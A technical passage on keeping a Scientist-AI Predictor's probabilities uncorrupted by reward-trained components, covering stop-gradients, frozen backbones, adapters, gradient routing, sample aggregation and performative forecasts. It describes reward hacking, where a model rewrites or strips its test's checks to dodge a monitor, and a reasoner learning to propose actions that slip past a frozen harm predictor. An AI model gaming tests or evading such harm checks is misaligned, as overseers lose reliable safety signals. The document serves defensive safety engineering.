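The Explainer and the Predictor need much of the same knowledge, so a builder has good reason to use one network for both. A second large network would cost about as much to train and run as the first and would mostly duplicate it. But if the Explainer, or any other reasoner on the shared network, is trained with rewards, that training can change the weights that produce the Predictor's probabilities.

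### One set of weights for two objectives

Take the compound with a 0.6 chance of inhibiting the enzyme. Suppose a single output q is both the reported probability and the probability with which the model answers "yes" for a reward. The builder minimizes the log loss minus λ times the expected 0/1 reward:

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q) − λ(0.4 + 0.2q).

The minimum lies where

q − 0.6 = 0.2λ · q(1 − q).

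The right-hand side is positive for any positive λ, so q ends up above 0.6 however little weight the reward gets. The same calculation for the question "will this cause harm?", when the correct probability is 3 per cent, pushes the answer down:

| Weight on the reward, λ | Reported probability, correct value 0.6 | Reported chance of harm, correct value 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 1.6% |
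| 5 | 0.77 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.15% |

At λ = 1, the expected log loss on the compound is within 1 per cent of its best value. At λ = 5, the action passes a 1 per cent limit on harm. Training can look healthy throughout because the log loss keeps q away from 0 and 1. On questions without recorded outcomes, there may be little or no log loss to keep q from these extremes.

If the answering policy has its own weights and its own output p, and reads q through a stop-gradient, the log loss sets q to 0.6 for every λ while the reward drives p to 1. The forecast q stays correct, and the policy still receives the maximum reward.

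### What a stop-gradient blocks and what freezing blocks

Training works backwards from a loss to find how a small change in each weight would change the loss. A stop-gradient, written sg(·), passes a value forward but makes this backward calculation treat the value as a constant. Freezing weights stops the optimizer from updating them, whatever the loss.

A network behind a stop-gradient can keep learning from its own loss, but a frozen network can't. Unlike a stop-gradient, frozen weights also let a training signal pass through to whatever supplies their inputs. Suppose a frozen model estimates harm as h = 0.5s, where s is the output of another network. If that network is rewarded for a low estimate, the gradient through the frozen model indicates that lowering s by 1 lowers h by 0.5. In a large model, the same calculation finds the input changes that lower the estimate fastest, whether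 or not they make the action safer.

A stop-gradient on h removes that guidance. The other network can then improve only by trying proposals and reinforcing those that score well. This is slower but can still find the model's errors. A builder who freezes the Predictor should therefore also stop gradients at its output.

### LawZero's split between past and future

Bengio and colleagues suggest a stop-gradient within the Predictor's own training. They divide its answers into Q_past, which covers the dataset, its causes and the mechanisms that explain it, and Q_future, which covers later events, including the effects of deployment. The objective becomes

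J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; Dₙ) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

The first term is for learning explanations from the records, and the second is for turning those explanations into forecasts. The stop-gradient is meant to keep forecast errors from changing the explanations.

Suppose a patient improves with probability 0.8 if the compound inhibits the enzyme and 0.1 if it doesn't. If the network's belief that the compound inhibits the enzyme is 0.6, the consistent forecast is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. If the network currently forecasts 0.8, training could remove the inconsistency by lowering the forecast to 0.52 or by raising the belief to 1. Gradient descent on the squared difference does both, and at first the belief rises 0.7 times as fast as the forecast falls. With the stop-gradient, training on this difference changes only the forecast.

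The construction relies on future events following the same causal mechanisms as past ones. Bengio and colleagues offer it as one sufficient way to meet Requirement 3.36, the ban on signals from consequences, but say they have not yet analysed whether it is enough for Requirement 5.4, the formal invariance.

When a neural network implements the formula, applying the stop-gradient to the value Q_past may not protect the belief, because the weights that compute Q_past may also compute Q_future. Suppose the raw score is a for the belief and a + b for the forecast, with weights a = 0.405 and b = 0, so that both probabilities are 0.6. If the forecast is trained towards 0.52 with the log loss, one step of size 1 lowers both weights by 0.08, and the belief about the compound drops from 0.60 to 0.58. The training signal bypasses Q_past and reaches a directly, because a is part of the forecast's score.

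In this small network, the damage is temporary because J_past pulls a back to 0.405 and b eventually absorbs the whole difference. But the pull is weaker for beliefs that the records barely constrain, and a large network may not have a spare weight for every forecast. The interference is fairly harmless as long as J_future only trains forecasts to be consistent. It becomes dangerous if a builder attaches a reward-trained component to the same weights and relies on sg(Q_past) to protect them.

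The fix is to compute the forecast from sg(a) + b, with the stop-gradient on the shared weight itself. Only b then changes, to −0.325, and the belief stays at 0.6. The forecasts still use the mechanisms learned from the past, as the construction requires, but training on them can no longer improve the shared part of the network, so forecasting needs enough weights of its own to compensate.

Requirement 3.28 also applies to simulated sequences that include the release of a forecast and what follows. It forbids any training signal from flowing back through the released forecast into the Predictor. In the random walk from earlier, where the expected Brier loss is q(1 − q), such a signal would push a forecast of 0.6 up to 0.75, because the walk is easier to predict there.

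### A robot's action head

Robotics has a well-documented example of a stop-gradient inside a large pretrained network. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) attached a smaller "action expert", which produces a robot's movements, to a backbone pretrained on images and text. In an earlier design called π0, gradients from the newly initialized expert flowed back into the backbone. A π0 robot told to put a spoon in the bin picked up a piece of trash instead.

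The backbone and the expert interact only in the attention layers, where each token collects information from other tokens. For the action tokens, the result is

E_a = P_ab · sg(V_b) + P_aa · V_a,

where V_b and V_a are the information held by the backbone's tokens and the action tokens, and P_ab and P_aa are the weights that the action tokens place on each. P_ab itself depends on the backbone's "keys", the vectors that determine which tokens attract attention. Driess and colleagues therefore stop the gradient at the keys as well. If they had blocked only V_b, the action loss could still have changed the backbone through the keys.

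Freezing the backbone resulted in 0 per cent performance because its pretraining had not included robot data. Driess and colleagues say a stop-gradient makes sense only if the backbone also learns to predict actions. They trained it to predict a coarser, tokenized version of the same movements, and also trained it on ordinary image and text data. This increased the computation needed for training by about 20 per cent, but π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach a similar level on a table-clearing task.

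Keeping image and text data in the training mix also helped, and on some tasks it was enough for the robots to follow instructions well without the stop-gradient. On DROID, a public robot benchmark, the insulated model scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with a margin of 0.09, so the difference could be noise.

The precedent also differs from a Scientist AI because the action expert learns by imitating recorded demonstrations and never receives a reward. Driess and colleagues measured how well the robots worked, not whether the backbone's probabilities stayed calibrated. Their results do suggest that a builder should train the Predictor on contextualized records of proofs and failed attempts before attaching a component that searches for proofs. Otherwise, the Predictor's internal features may lack the information the new component needs.

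### World models beneath reward-trained agents

Dreamer, a series of game-playing and robot-control agents, comes closer to the present problem because its policy, called the actor, learns from reward. A world model predicts what will follow from each action, and the actor trains on those predictions. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) holds the world model fixed while the actor learns, so the actor's gradients do not affect the model's representations. *DayDreamer* (2022), which trained physical robots, explains that such gradients would make the predictions incorrect and overly optimistic. The actor scores higher when the world model predicts more reward than its actions would really earn, so gradients from the actor would train the model to overpredict reward.

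The third version shows that the separation is compatible with strong results. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) used separate networks and losses for the world model, the actor and a "critic" that estimates future reward. With one configuration, the agent outperformed specialized methods across more than 150 tasks. The world model also learns about reward, but only as another quantity to predict accurately. A Predictor can likewise estimate how a grader will respond without being rewarded for the response.

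The Dreamer papers differ in whether the actor receives gradients through the fixed world model. The original, *Dream to Control* (2019), passes gradients through the model's predicted dynamics to the actor, using an approximation when actions are discrete. The 2023 version puts a stop-gradient around the actor's estimated gain and reinforces actions that did better than expected. *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State-Space World Models* (2025) returns to passing gradients through the dynamics. All three prevent the actor's loss from changing the world model's weights, but in the two that pass gradients through the model, those gradients also contain information about how the actor can change its actions to exploit the model's errors.

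A reward-trained component can still influence the world model through its training data when gradients are blocked. In *Multimodal Dreaming* (2025), no gradient passes between the world model and the actor in either direction, but the world model trains on whatever the current actor collects. Suppose a reward-trained component orders assays only for compounds that look promising, and 85 per cent come back positive. Unless the records include the reason for each choice, a Predictor trained on them may assign an ordinary compound a 0.85 probability of testing positive.

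Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), avoids this by learning from a fixed set of 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play. It is also the version of Dreamer most like a shared language model, because a single transformer predicts the video, actions and rewards. The agent's tokens can attend to the video tokens, but no other tokens can attend to the agent's. Without that restriction, the model's predictions of the future could depend directly on the agent's task. A stop-gradient would not prevent this, because it blocks only the backward signal and leaves the forward pass unchanged.

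During reinforcement learning, Hafner and colleagues froze the transformer and trained only the small policy and value heads on top. The agent obtained an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of hour-long episodes and a diamond in 0.7 per cent. No earlier agent had reached diamonds from recorded play alone. The researchers report that training the whole transformer took more compute and brought only small additional benefits. It also required them to keep applying the prediction losses to preserve the model's abilities. Keeping those losses would not be enough to protect a Predictor, because the log loss was applied to q throughout the opening example and q still moved to 0.65.

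An earlier stage of Dreamer 4 isolates the backbone less well. Before the reinforcement learning, the transformer learns to imitate the actions in sequences that accomplished a task, and the description does not indicate that the gradient from this loss stops at the head. Imitating selected successes is close to training on reward, as the filtered traces showed. A builder who copies the final stage should check how the backbone was trained before it was frozen.

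Hafner and colleagues did protect the video predictions from that selection. Half of their training sequences were ordinary play and half were successes, and they applied the prediction loss only to the ordinary half, "to avoid optimistic generations". Suppose digging in a certain kind of place finds iron 10 per cent of the time in ordinary play and every time in the successes. A model trained equally on both would predict iron 55 per cent of the time.

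### Adapters on a fixed model

A small head can only use what the frozen network computes, but an adapter can alter the computation in every layer without changing the stored weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) replaces a weight matrix W with W + γBA, where γ is a constant, and training changes only the two thin matrices A and B. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights, and a rank-1 adapter adds 8,192. The network is the reasoner when the adapter is on and the unchanged Predictor when it is off.

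Freezing the backbone seems to weaken reward training very little. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports that even rank-1 adapters matched full training when the reward was for correct answers to mathematics problems. Its explanation is that a reward carries roughly one bit of information per attempt. A run with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each provides about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters to store them in. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the results, puts the compute needed at about 67 per cent of that for full training.

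Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much smaller. Their adapter keeps the main directions of each weight matrix fixed and learns only a short list of numbers that recombine them, which many layers can share. These are average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Parameters trained by reward | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
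| None | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 13 | 50.1% | not reported |
| 196 | 53.2% | 43.7% |
| 392 | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% | 55.0% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 59.5% |

The headline result is that training 13 parameters raised accuracy on grade-school problems from 76 to 91 per cent. The fuller results put the same model at 88.2 per cent on that benchmark before training, so the size of the gain depends on which baseline is right. Training 13 parameters by imitation reached only 83 per cent.

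Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining may have included similar problems, which would make the skill easy to bring out. For that reason, Thinking Machines Lab used Llama in its first experiments. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, by Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti, reports a contrary result from smaller models. Its rank-8 adapters consistently failed to learn to reason on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained for less than a day on one graphics processor.

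The robot's frozen backbone failed while these frozen language models did well, probably because the language models had already learned a lot of mathematics. Adapters also change the computation inside the network, whereas a separate head only receives the network's output. Freezing therefore reduces performance least where the Predictor has already learned the subject and reward training only needs to elicit that knowledge.

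The tiny adapters also show that the size of an update is a poor guide to its effect. Thirteen parameters, stored in 26 bytes, raised average accuracy by about ten points. A small adapter therefore isn't necessarily harmless, and its size doesn't justify merging it into the Predictor. Merging adds BA to W permanently, usually to make the model faster or simpler to run. Morris and colleagues merged theirs at every training step because their text-generation software could not run such small adapters. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a system that answered Predictor queries from the merged copy would return the reasoner's probabilities.

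Sharing a backbone this way has two ongoing drawbacks. If the Predictor later learns from new records, W changes and the adapter no longer fits it exactly, so the builder may have to retrain the adapter after each update. The reasoner's text also becomes riskier as training data for the Predictor, because both start from the same weights, and subliminal transfer was strongest under that condition.

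### Routing gradients by example

A stop-gradient treats every training example alike. *Gradient Routing* (2024), by Alex Cloud and others, lets the builder choose which parts of the network each example can update. A mask multiplies the gradient on each connection, usually by 0 to block it or 1 to let it through.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used gradient routing to deal with cheating. They added two adapters, "retain" and "forget", to a frozen model. When a monitor flagged an attempt as a cheat, only the forget adapter learned from it, at double strength. Both adapters learned from all other attempts. After training, the researchers removed the forget adapter.

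They tested the method on Qwen3-8B with the arithmetic puzzle described earlier, in which a model can pass by rewriting its own test. Their monitor caught every attempt that replaced the test with a trivial one, but no other kind of cheating. When they penalized flagged attempts, the model stopped replacing the test and instead removed one of the test's checks, on about 26 per cent of attempts. With routing, the model cheated on up to 38 per cent of attempts during training, but on almost none after they removed the forget adapter. Its solve rate when cheating was impossible was also about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's.

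In a control experiment more relevant to a world model, Ward and colleagues let both adapters learn from every attempt and then removed the forget adapter as before. The model still cheated about 22 per cent of the time. Removing the adapter did not remove what the model had learned from the reward, because the remaining weights had learned it too. A builder should therefore set up the boundary before the first reward update.

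The method is better suited to cleaning up a reasoner than to protecting a Predictor, since the retain adapter still learns from reward on every unflagged attempt. A Predictor's mask should depend on the loss and block all reward gradients, whether or not anyone has noticed cheating. Ward and colleagues also trained the retain adapter on its own in a separate environment that allowed no cheating, because otherwise nothing would have directly trained the configuration they planned to deploy. Likewise, a Predictor that will answer with the adapter off should also train with it off.

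They also found a problem with Adam, the usual optimizer. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of its gradient's size, which would cancel much of the routing's effect on update size. They corrected this by computing the estimate from the gradient before routing. A builder who multiplies a reward loss by 0.01 to limit its influence has the same problem. On weights that learn only from that loss, the gradient and the estimate of its size both shrink a hundredfold, so the step stays almost the same.

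### What still gets through

The boundaries protect different things, and each has a price:

| Boundary | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | Memory and computation for two models | Data that one produces or selects for the other |
| Stop-gradient, Predictor still learning | Its own loss must teach the features that the head needs | Shared weights reached by another path; data chosen by the head |
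| Frozen Predictor with a small head | Poor results if the Predictor lacks the relevant knowledge | Gradients through the frozen weights; exploitation of its errors |
| Frozen Predictor with adapters | Retraining when the Predictor changes | Merging, later unfreezing, and the reasoner's text as training data |
| Gradient routing | Labels for the examples, and changes to the optimizer | Unwanted behaviour that nobody flags |

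Builders can easily overlook shared parts such as the embeddings, the vectors that represent each word. They may freeze the main layers but keep training the embeddings because the reasoner needs a few new symbols. That training affects every Predictor query containing a word whose embedding has changed.

Normalization can cause a leak without any gradient. Some networks subtract a running average from each feature and update that average on every batch. Suppose unusual inputs during reward training raise the average by 1 for a feature that feeds directly into the Predictor's raw score. For the same compound, the score falls from 0.41 to −0.59 and the probability from 0.60 to 0.36. Most current language models use normalization without a running average, but two components could still share its learned scale factors.

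The optimizer can also connect components whose losses are separate. Many training programs limit the combined size of all gradients. If the Predictor's gradient has size 0.6, the reasoner's has size 8 and the limit is 1, the program shrinks both about eightfold. The Predictor's update keeps its direction, but its size now depends on the reward. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights, and momentum from earlier steps can also move weights whose current gradient is zero.

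Even if a boundary fully protects the Predictor's weights, a reasoner can still exploit the Predictor's existing errors. Suppose 1,000 possible actions each carry a 3 per cent chance of harm, and the frozen Predictor assigns 3 per cent to 990 of them and 0.1 per cent to the other 10. Its average estimate is 2.97 per cent, so it looks very accurate overall. If the Scaffold blocks any action with an estimate above 1 per cent, it blocks 99 per cent of randomly chosen actions. But a reasoner that is rewarded only when an action gets through can learn to propose only the other 10, and the Scaffold then blocks none of its proposals, even though the Predictor's probabilities haven't changed.

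Ward and colleagues kept their monitor's verdicts out of the reward to avoid teaching the model to evade the monitor. The same precaution makes sense here. A builder can train the reasoner in an isolated environment without the Scaffold's harm check and add the check after training. The reasoner may still find the ten actions by chance, but training will not have favoured them for getting past the Predictor.

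### Implementation checklist

1. **List everything the Predictor reads.** Include embeddings, normalization factors and running averages, output layers and any adapters. Write down which losses may change each item.
2. **Trace the backbone's history.** Check that no earlier stage trained it on rewards or selected successes, because freezing preserves whatever is already there.
3. **Freeze the Predictor during reward training and stop gradients at its output.** If it has to keep learning, train it only on its own loss and refit the reasoner afterwards.
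4. **Block both directions in attention.** Stop gradients at the Predictor's keys and values, and prevent its tokens from reading the reasoner's.
5. **Protect shared weights as well as shared values.** Where forecasts reuse the weights behind past beliefs, put the stop-gradient on those weights.
6. **Separate the optimizers.** Use separate gradient limits, momentum and weight decay, and leave frozen weights out of the optimizer altogether.
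7. **Run one step on the reward loss alone.** Compare every Predictor weight and running average before and after, bit by bit. A gradient of zero is not enough.
8. **Break the boundary on purpose.** Remove the stop-gradient in a test copy, unfreeze the weights and confirm that the comparison detects the change.
9. **Keep adapters in separate files.** Load the Predictor from its original weights, and never answer its queries from a merged copy.
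10. **Control the data separately.** Fix the Predictor's dataset before reward training starts, or record what the reasoner selected and why. Outputs from deployment need their own rules before they enter a later dataset.
11. **Keep the Predictor's harm estimates out of the reasoner's reward.** This includes indirect rewards for actions that pass the Scaffold.
12. **Treat any later unfreezing or merging as a new Predictor.** Repeat the calibration and safety tests, however small the change to the weights.

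## Combining samples at answer time and reusing deployment records

The Scaffold can distort an answer by combining the Predictor's samples badly, even if no reward has influenced the Predictor. It usually has several samples to combine, because each set of statements from the Explainer leads the Predictor to a slightly different probability. It can average them, take a vote, or keep the most confident one, and these rules can give very different answers.

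### Averages, votes and the most confident sample

Suppose the right probability is 0.7, which is 0.847 in log-odds, and each sample's log-odds contain normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the most confident sample has log-odds of about 0.847 + 0.5 × 1.77 = 1.73, a probability of 0.85. With 100 samples, the probability rises to 0.89. The whole error comes from picking the most confident sample, since the individual samples are unbiased.

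The table gives typical results for 16 samples with this noise:

| Rule | Right answer 0.7 | Right chance of harm 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 0.69 | 3.4% |
| Average the log-odds | 0.70 | 3.0% |
| Share of samples above one half | 0.95 | almost 0% |
| Keep the most confident sample | 0.85 | 1.3% |

With 100 samples, the last rule reports 0.9 per cent for the harm, and the answer passes a 1 per cent limit.

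The right average depends on why the samples differ. If they are noisy estimates of the same probability, averaging the log-odds recovers it. If each sample assumes a different explanation, as in the lake example, the plain average is correct by the law of total probability. That gave 0.59 for the lake, while averaging the log-odds would give 0.63. Bengio and colleagues use the plain average. When the chances of harm are small, it also gives a higher, more cautious estimate than averaging the log-odds, as the table shows.

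A vote counts answers instead of probabilities, so an answer can win almost every vote without being almost certainly true. Suppose a model's samples answer A 60 per cent of the time and B otherwise, and those frequencies match the evidence. A vote of 101 samples then picks A about 98 per cent of the time, but the chance that A is true is still 0.6, which the vote share estimates to within about 0.05. Voting raises accuracy from 52 to almost 60 per cent, but a Scaffold that reports the winner as near-certain overstates the probability that it is true.

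*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the two ways a majority vote can go wrong. The most common answer in the sample may differ from the answer the model is most likely to give, or the model's most likely answer may itself be wrong. Drawing more samples fixes the first problem but not the second.

An outcome-trained reasoner can distort the result of even a good rule if it decides which samples count. If it discards the lower eight of the 16 samples as poorly argued, the average log-odds of the rest correspond to a probability of 0.77 instead of 0.7. Stopping the sampling as soon as the running average looks favourable has a similar effect. The Scaffold should fix the number of samples in advance and use all of them.

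### When the combined answer becomes a training target

Sampling 16 times for every query takes a lot of compute, so a builder may want to train the Predictor to give the combined answer in one step. With the most-confident rule, the Predictor learns 0.85. If the builder repeats the process and the noise stays the same, the Predictor learns 0.93 in the next round and 0.97 in the one after. The plain average also drifts, but slowly and towards 0.5, going from 0.7 to about 0.61 in ten rounds. The builder has to keep the records in the objective to prevent this drift.

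*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned the same loop into a reward. It sampled 64 responses to each unlabelled question, took the most common answer as the label, and gave a reward of 1 to responses that matched it. Training on the test questions without their answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent on MATH-500, but its score on the science questions of GPQA fell from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) reports an average gain of 20.4 points from this reward across 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

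These are gains in accuracy, but the reward works against calibration. For the model that answers A with probability p, the expected reward is 0.98 for A and 0.02 for B, so the slope with respect to the raw score is 0.96p(1 − p). The slope for a reward based on correct answers was 0.2p(1 − p). Rewarding agreement with its own majority therefore pushes the model towards certainty almost five times as hard as rewarding correct answers does. The direction of the push also doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so the model would move towards A even if B were correct on most of these questions.

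He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, which shares several authors with TTRL. If the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely, its probability converges to 1. The vote also discards information that could correct it. Mehrish and Vascon point out that it discards any right answer that is in the minority, and *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same criticism of reducing dozens of responses to one label.

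### Rewarding confidence directly

Other methods do not use a vote. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced Intuitor, whose only reward is "self-certainty", a measure of how far the model's next-word probabilities are from uniform. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) summarizes two other methods from 2025, EM-RL and RENT, which reward low entropy and so also favor concentrated predictions.

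For a yes-or-no answer with probability p, the slope of a negative-entropy reward is p(1 − p) · ln(p/(1 − p)), which is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. Training on this reward therefore moves a probability of 0.6 to 1 and a 3 per cent chance of harm to 0, without evidence on either question. In practice, these methods reward certainty about words, which is only loosely related to certainty about an answer.

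He et al. compared five such rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base: majority voting, self-certainty, two entropy measures and the probability of the whole response. At first, majority voting matched or beat training on true answers, but later its reward kept rising while accuracy fell. All five rewards led to gains and then collapse, and the most stable settings the team found only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the response's probability made answers very short, because every extra word lowers that probability, and the entropy rewards led to repetitive text. Majority voting and self-certainty degraded more gradually.

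They also trained the model on 25 single problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same failure when votes determine the reward. A popular false answer earns the reward and gains votes in each round. The paper proposes checking answers with external tools. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is named after the phase in which training drives out correct answers.

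But amplifying initial preferences can't explain all the gains, because in one of Zuo and colleagues' runs the accuracy of the majority vote itself kept improving. Work by He and colleagues partly explains this. They trained a model on each of six problems for which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong, and it began to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so a change that strengthens an error on one can help with another.

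However, *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse to this sharing between problems and finds that it grows with the size of the training set. This fits He and colleagues' finding that small, specialized datasets avoid collapse. But avoiding collapse is not enough for a Predictor, because accuracy can hold steady while every probability moves towards 0 or 1.

### Confidence trained on votes

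The difference between a vote's winner and its share also shows up in experiments. In *TTCL*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to state a confidence with each answer and scored that confidence with the Brier loss, without using the true answers. In one version, the target was 1 if the answer matched the majority and 0 otherwise. In the other, it was the answer's share of the votes. In the example with 101 samples, the best confidence to state for A is 0.98 in the first version and 0.6 in the second.

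On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B's calibration error was 0.595 with majority labels as the target and 0.065 with vote shares. On factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the errors were 0.836 and 0.155, respectively. The scoring rule was proper in every case, so the difference came from the choice of target.

Vote shares are still only as reliable as the samples they come from. Zhang and colleagues prove that their calibration objective differs from the ideal one by at most twice the average gap between an answer's vote share and its actual chance of being right. That gap can be large. After this training, Qwen3-8B had an error of 0.330 on HotpotQA and answered only 15 per cent of the questions correctly.

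Their method also rewards answers for matching the majority, which raises the vote shares that serve as confidence targets. Zhang and colleagues warn that this can end with every sample giving the same wrong answer at a confidence near 1. They therefore store the initial model's vote shares as the targets and move them only 1 per cent towards the current shares after each pass through the data. The original shares still have 74 per cent of the weight after 30 passes, which slows the feedback considerably but does not remove it.

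Like the answer-key reward, a reward for self-agreement or confidence breaks Requirement 3.34 but doesn't clearly break the ban on signals from consequences, since nothing outside the model affects the reward. An audit that looked only for feedback from the world would miss this kind of reward.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Feedback from the world starts when the Scaffold releases an answer. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a prediction performative if it can influence its own outcome. They use a bank run as an example. If a newspaper's AI publishes the probability q, the run happens with probability

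f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

A forecast is accurate after its release only if f(q) = q, which holds at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A forecaster that takes its own influence into account and minimizes its expected Brier loss chooses none of these:

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
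| 1.00 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

The best-scoring forecast is that a bank run is certain. Announcing it makes a run almost certain, but the forecast is still 5 percentage points too high. Under the log score, the best forecast would be about 97 per cent, and a run would then be about 94 per cent likely.

When a forecast q matches the probability it produces, so that f(q) = q, the slope of the Brier loss is f′(q)(1 − 2q). Unless the forecast has no influence at that point or equals one half, the slope is not zero, and a small dishonest shift improves the score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases in which the only accurate forecast doesn't score best. Under mild smoothness conditions, the best-scoring forecast almost never both matches the probability it produces and lies strictly between the extremes. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the distance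 between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10.

For a single yes-or-no question, some scoring rules can make the error arbitrarily small, provided there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. These rules must penalize errors near some probabilities exponentially more than errors near others. They also still give some accurate forecasts higher scores than others, so they can reward a forecaster for causing the bank run. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. A Predictor answers yes-or-no queries, but a released answer can affect the outcomes of many queries together, so the two-outcome result provides only limited reassurance.

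### What may pass through a released value

Requirement 3.28 keeps training signals from flowing back through a released forecast into the Predictor. It applies equally to adjustments of the prediction at answer time. It also requires the Predictor to learn to answer questions such as "how likely is a run if the Scaffold releases 0.1?".

In the bank example, the Predictor should learn the whole function f. The Scaffold can then apply the consistency condition from earlier,

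q = Q(y | x, do(release q)).

It can find the solutions by querying the Predictor on a grid of possible releases and looking for points where the answer crosses the released value. This reads the Predictor without changing it. A grid with steps of 0.01 would locate the solutions at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

The Scaffold needs the full list of solutions before it can apply its audited rule, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm, which here is 0.1. A simpler search would start with a guess, predict what would happen if the Scaffold released it, and use the result as the next guess. The starting guess would then determine the solution, instead of the audited rule. The search ends at 0.1 if it starts from 0.55 and at 0.9 if it starts from 0.65, and it never settles on 0.6 unless it starts there.

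Sometimes no value satisfies the condition. Suppose people react against forecasts, so that an event has probability 0.8 if the forecast is below 0.5 and 0.2 otherwise. Bengio and colleagues allow the Scaffold to release the value that comes closest to satisfying the condition, which here is about 0.5 and still wrong by 0.3. A sensible addition would be to have the Scaffold give no prediction when this gap exceeds a set limit.

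### Admitting deployment records

Once the Scaffold has released answers, their outcomes are useful data. They are often the only evidence about how people respond to the system. Bengio and colleagues admit them only to the enlarged dataset of a later run, as contextualized records, and leave the details to the builder. The following procedure is one way to do it:

1. **Close the dataset before training.** Store later outcomes where neither the training program nor the people choosing its settings can use them for the current run.
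2. **Log every decision, including refusals.** Record the query, its context, the solutions found, the value released or withheld, and the versions of the Predictor and the Scaffold.
3. **Separate facts from claims.** "The Scaffold released 0.1 on 3 May" is a fact, and so is a measured outcome. "The Predictor gave 0.1" is not evidence about the bank, and a newspaper article that repeats the number is not an independent source.
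4. **Admit records by a rule fixed in advance.** Taking every record from a given period prevents anyone from choosing the ones that turned out well.
5. **Train again from the original kind of starting point.** Continuing from the old weights would make the previous Predictor the new initial state, which the safety theorem's rarity assumption doesn't cover.

The released value in the second step matters most. Suppose the Scaffold publishes the first Predictor's forecast of 0.65 for many similar banks, and 66 per cent of them suffer runs. A second Predictor trained only on the outcomes learns that a run has a probability of 0.66. If its training data also include the released values, it can learn that a run has this probability when the Scaffold publishes 0.65. It still can't learn what would follow a forecast of 0.1, because the Scaffold never released one. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating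 harmless toy situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset, which would give the Predictor some of the missing variety in forecasts.

### Feedback across generations

Repeated retraining can bring back some of the excluded feedback even if every training run follows the rules. In the bank example, suppose each generation learns only how often bank runs occurred under the previous generation's forecasts. If the first forecast is 0.65, the tenth retrained Predictor publishes about 0.83, but if the first forecast is 0.55, it publishes about 0.22. No training run rewards any outcome, yet a difference of 0.1 in the first forecast determines whether the system ends up calming depositors or frightening them.

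Oesterheld and colleagues regard this kind of retraining as safer than optimizing the score directly. Under suitable conditions, it leads to an accurate forecast, and the starting point determines which one, so the procedure doesn't search for the outcome that is easiest to predict. This is an advantage over a forecaster that would publish 1.00, but it doesn't protect against a bad starting point. If an overconfident Predictor made the first forecasts, events may shift to match them.

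In the random walk from earlier, every forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 comes true, so retraining has nothing to correct. With 100 new outcomes per generation and no older data, chance alone moves a forecast of 0.5 by about 0.05 each time. After 25 generations, the forecast could be almost anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4. Keeping the old records reduces the total drift to about 0.06, however many generations follow, because each new batch is a smaller share of the data. For the bank, old records slow the movement but don't change its direction.

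The formal requirements don't rule out this drift. Consequence-invariance covers only shuffles that leave the past unchanged, and an outcome becomes part of the past as soon as it enters the dataset. Each run can therefore be invariant while the sequence of runs is not. The safety theorem likewise covers a single Predictor trained on a fixed dataset. Bengio and colleagues can fairly reply that a Predictor has no incentive to shape its successor's data, because no run rewards it for doing so, but the effect on the data remains.

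Choosing between generations by forecast error would restore the incentive, just as choosing between released versions does. In the bank example, it would favour forecasts near 0.1 or 0.9 over 0.6.

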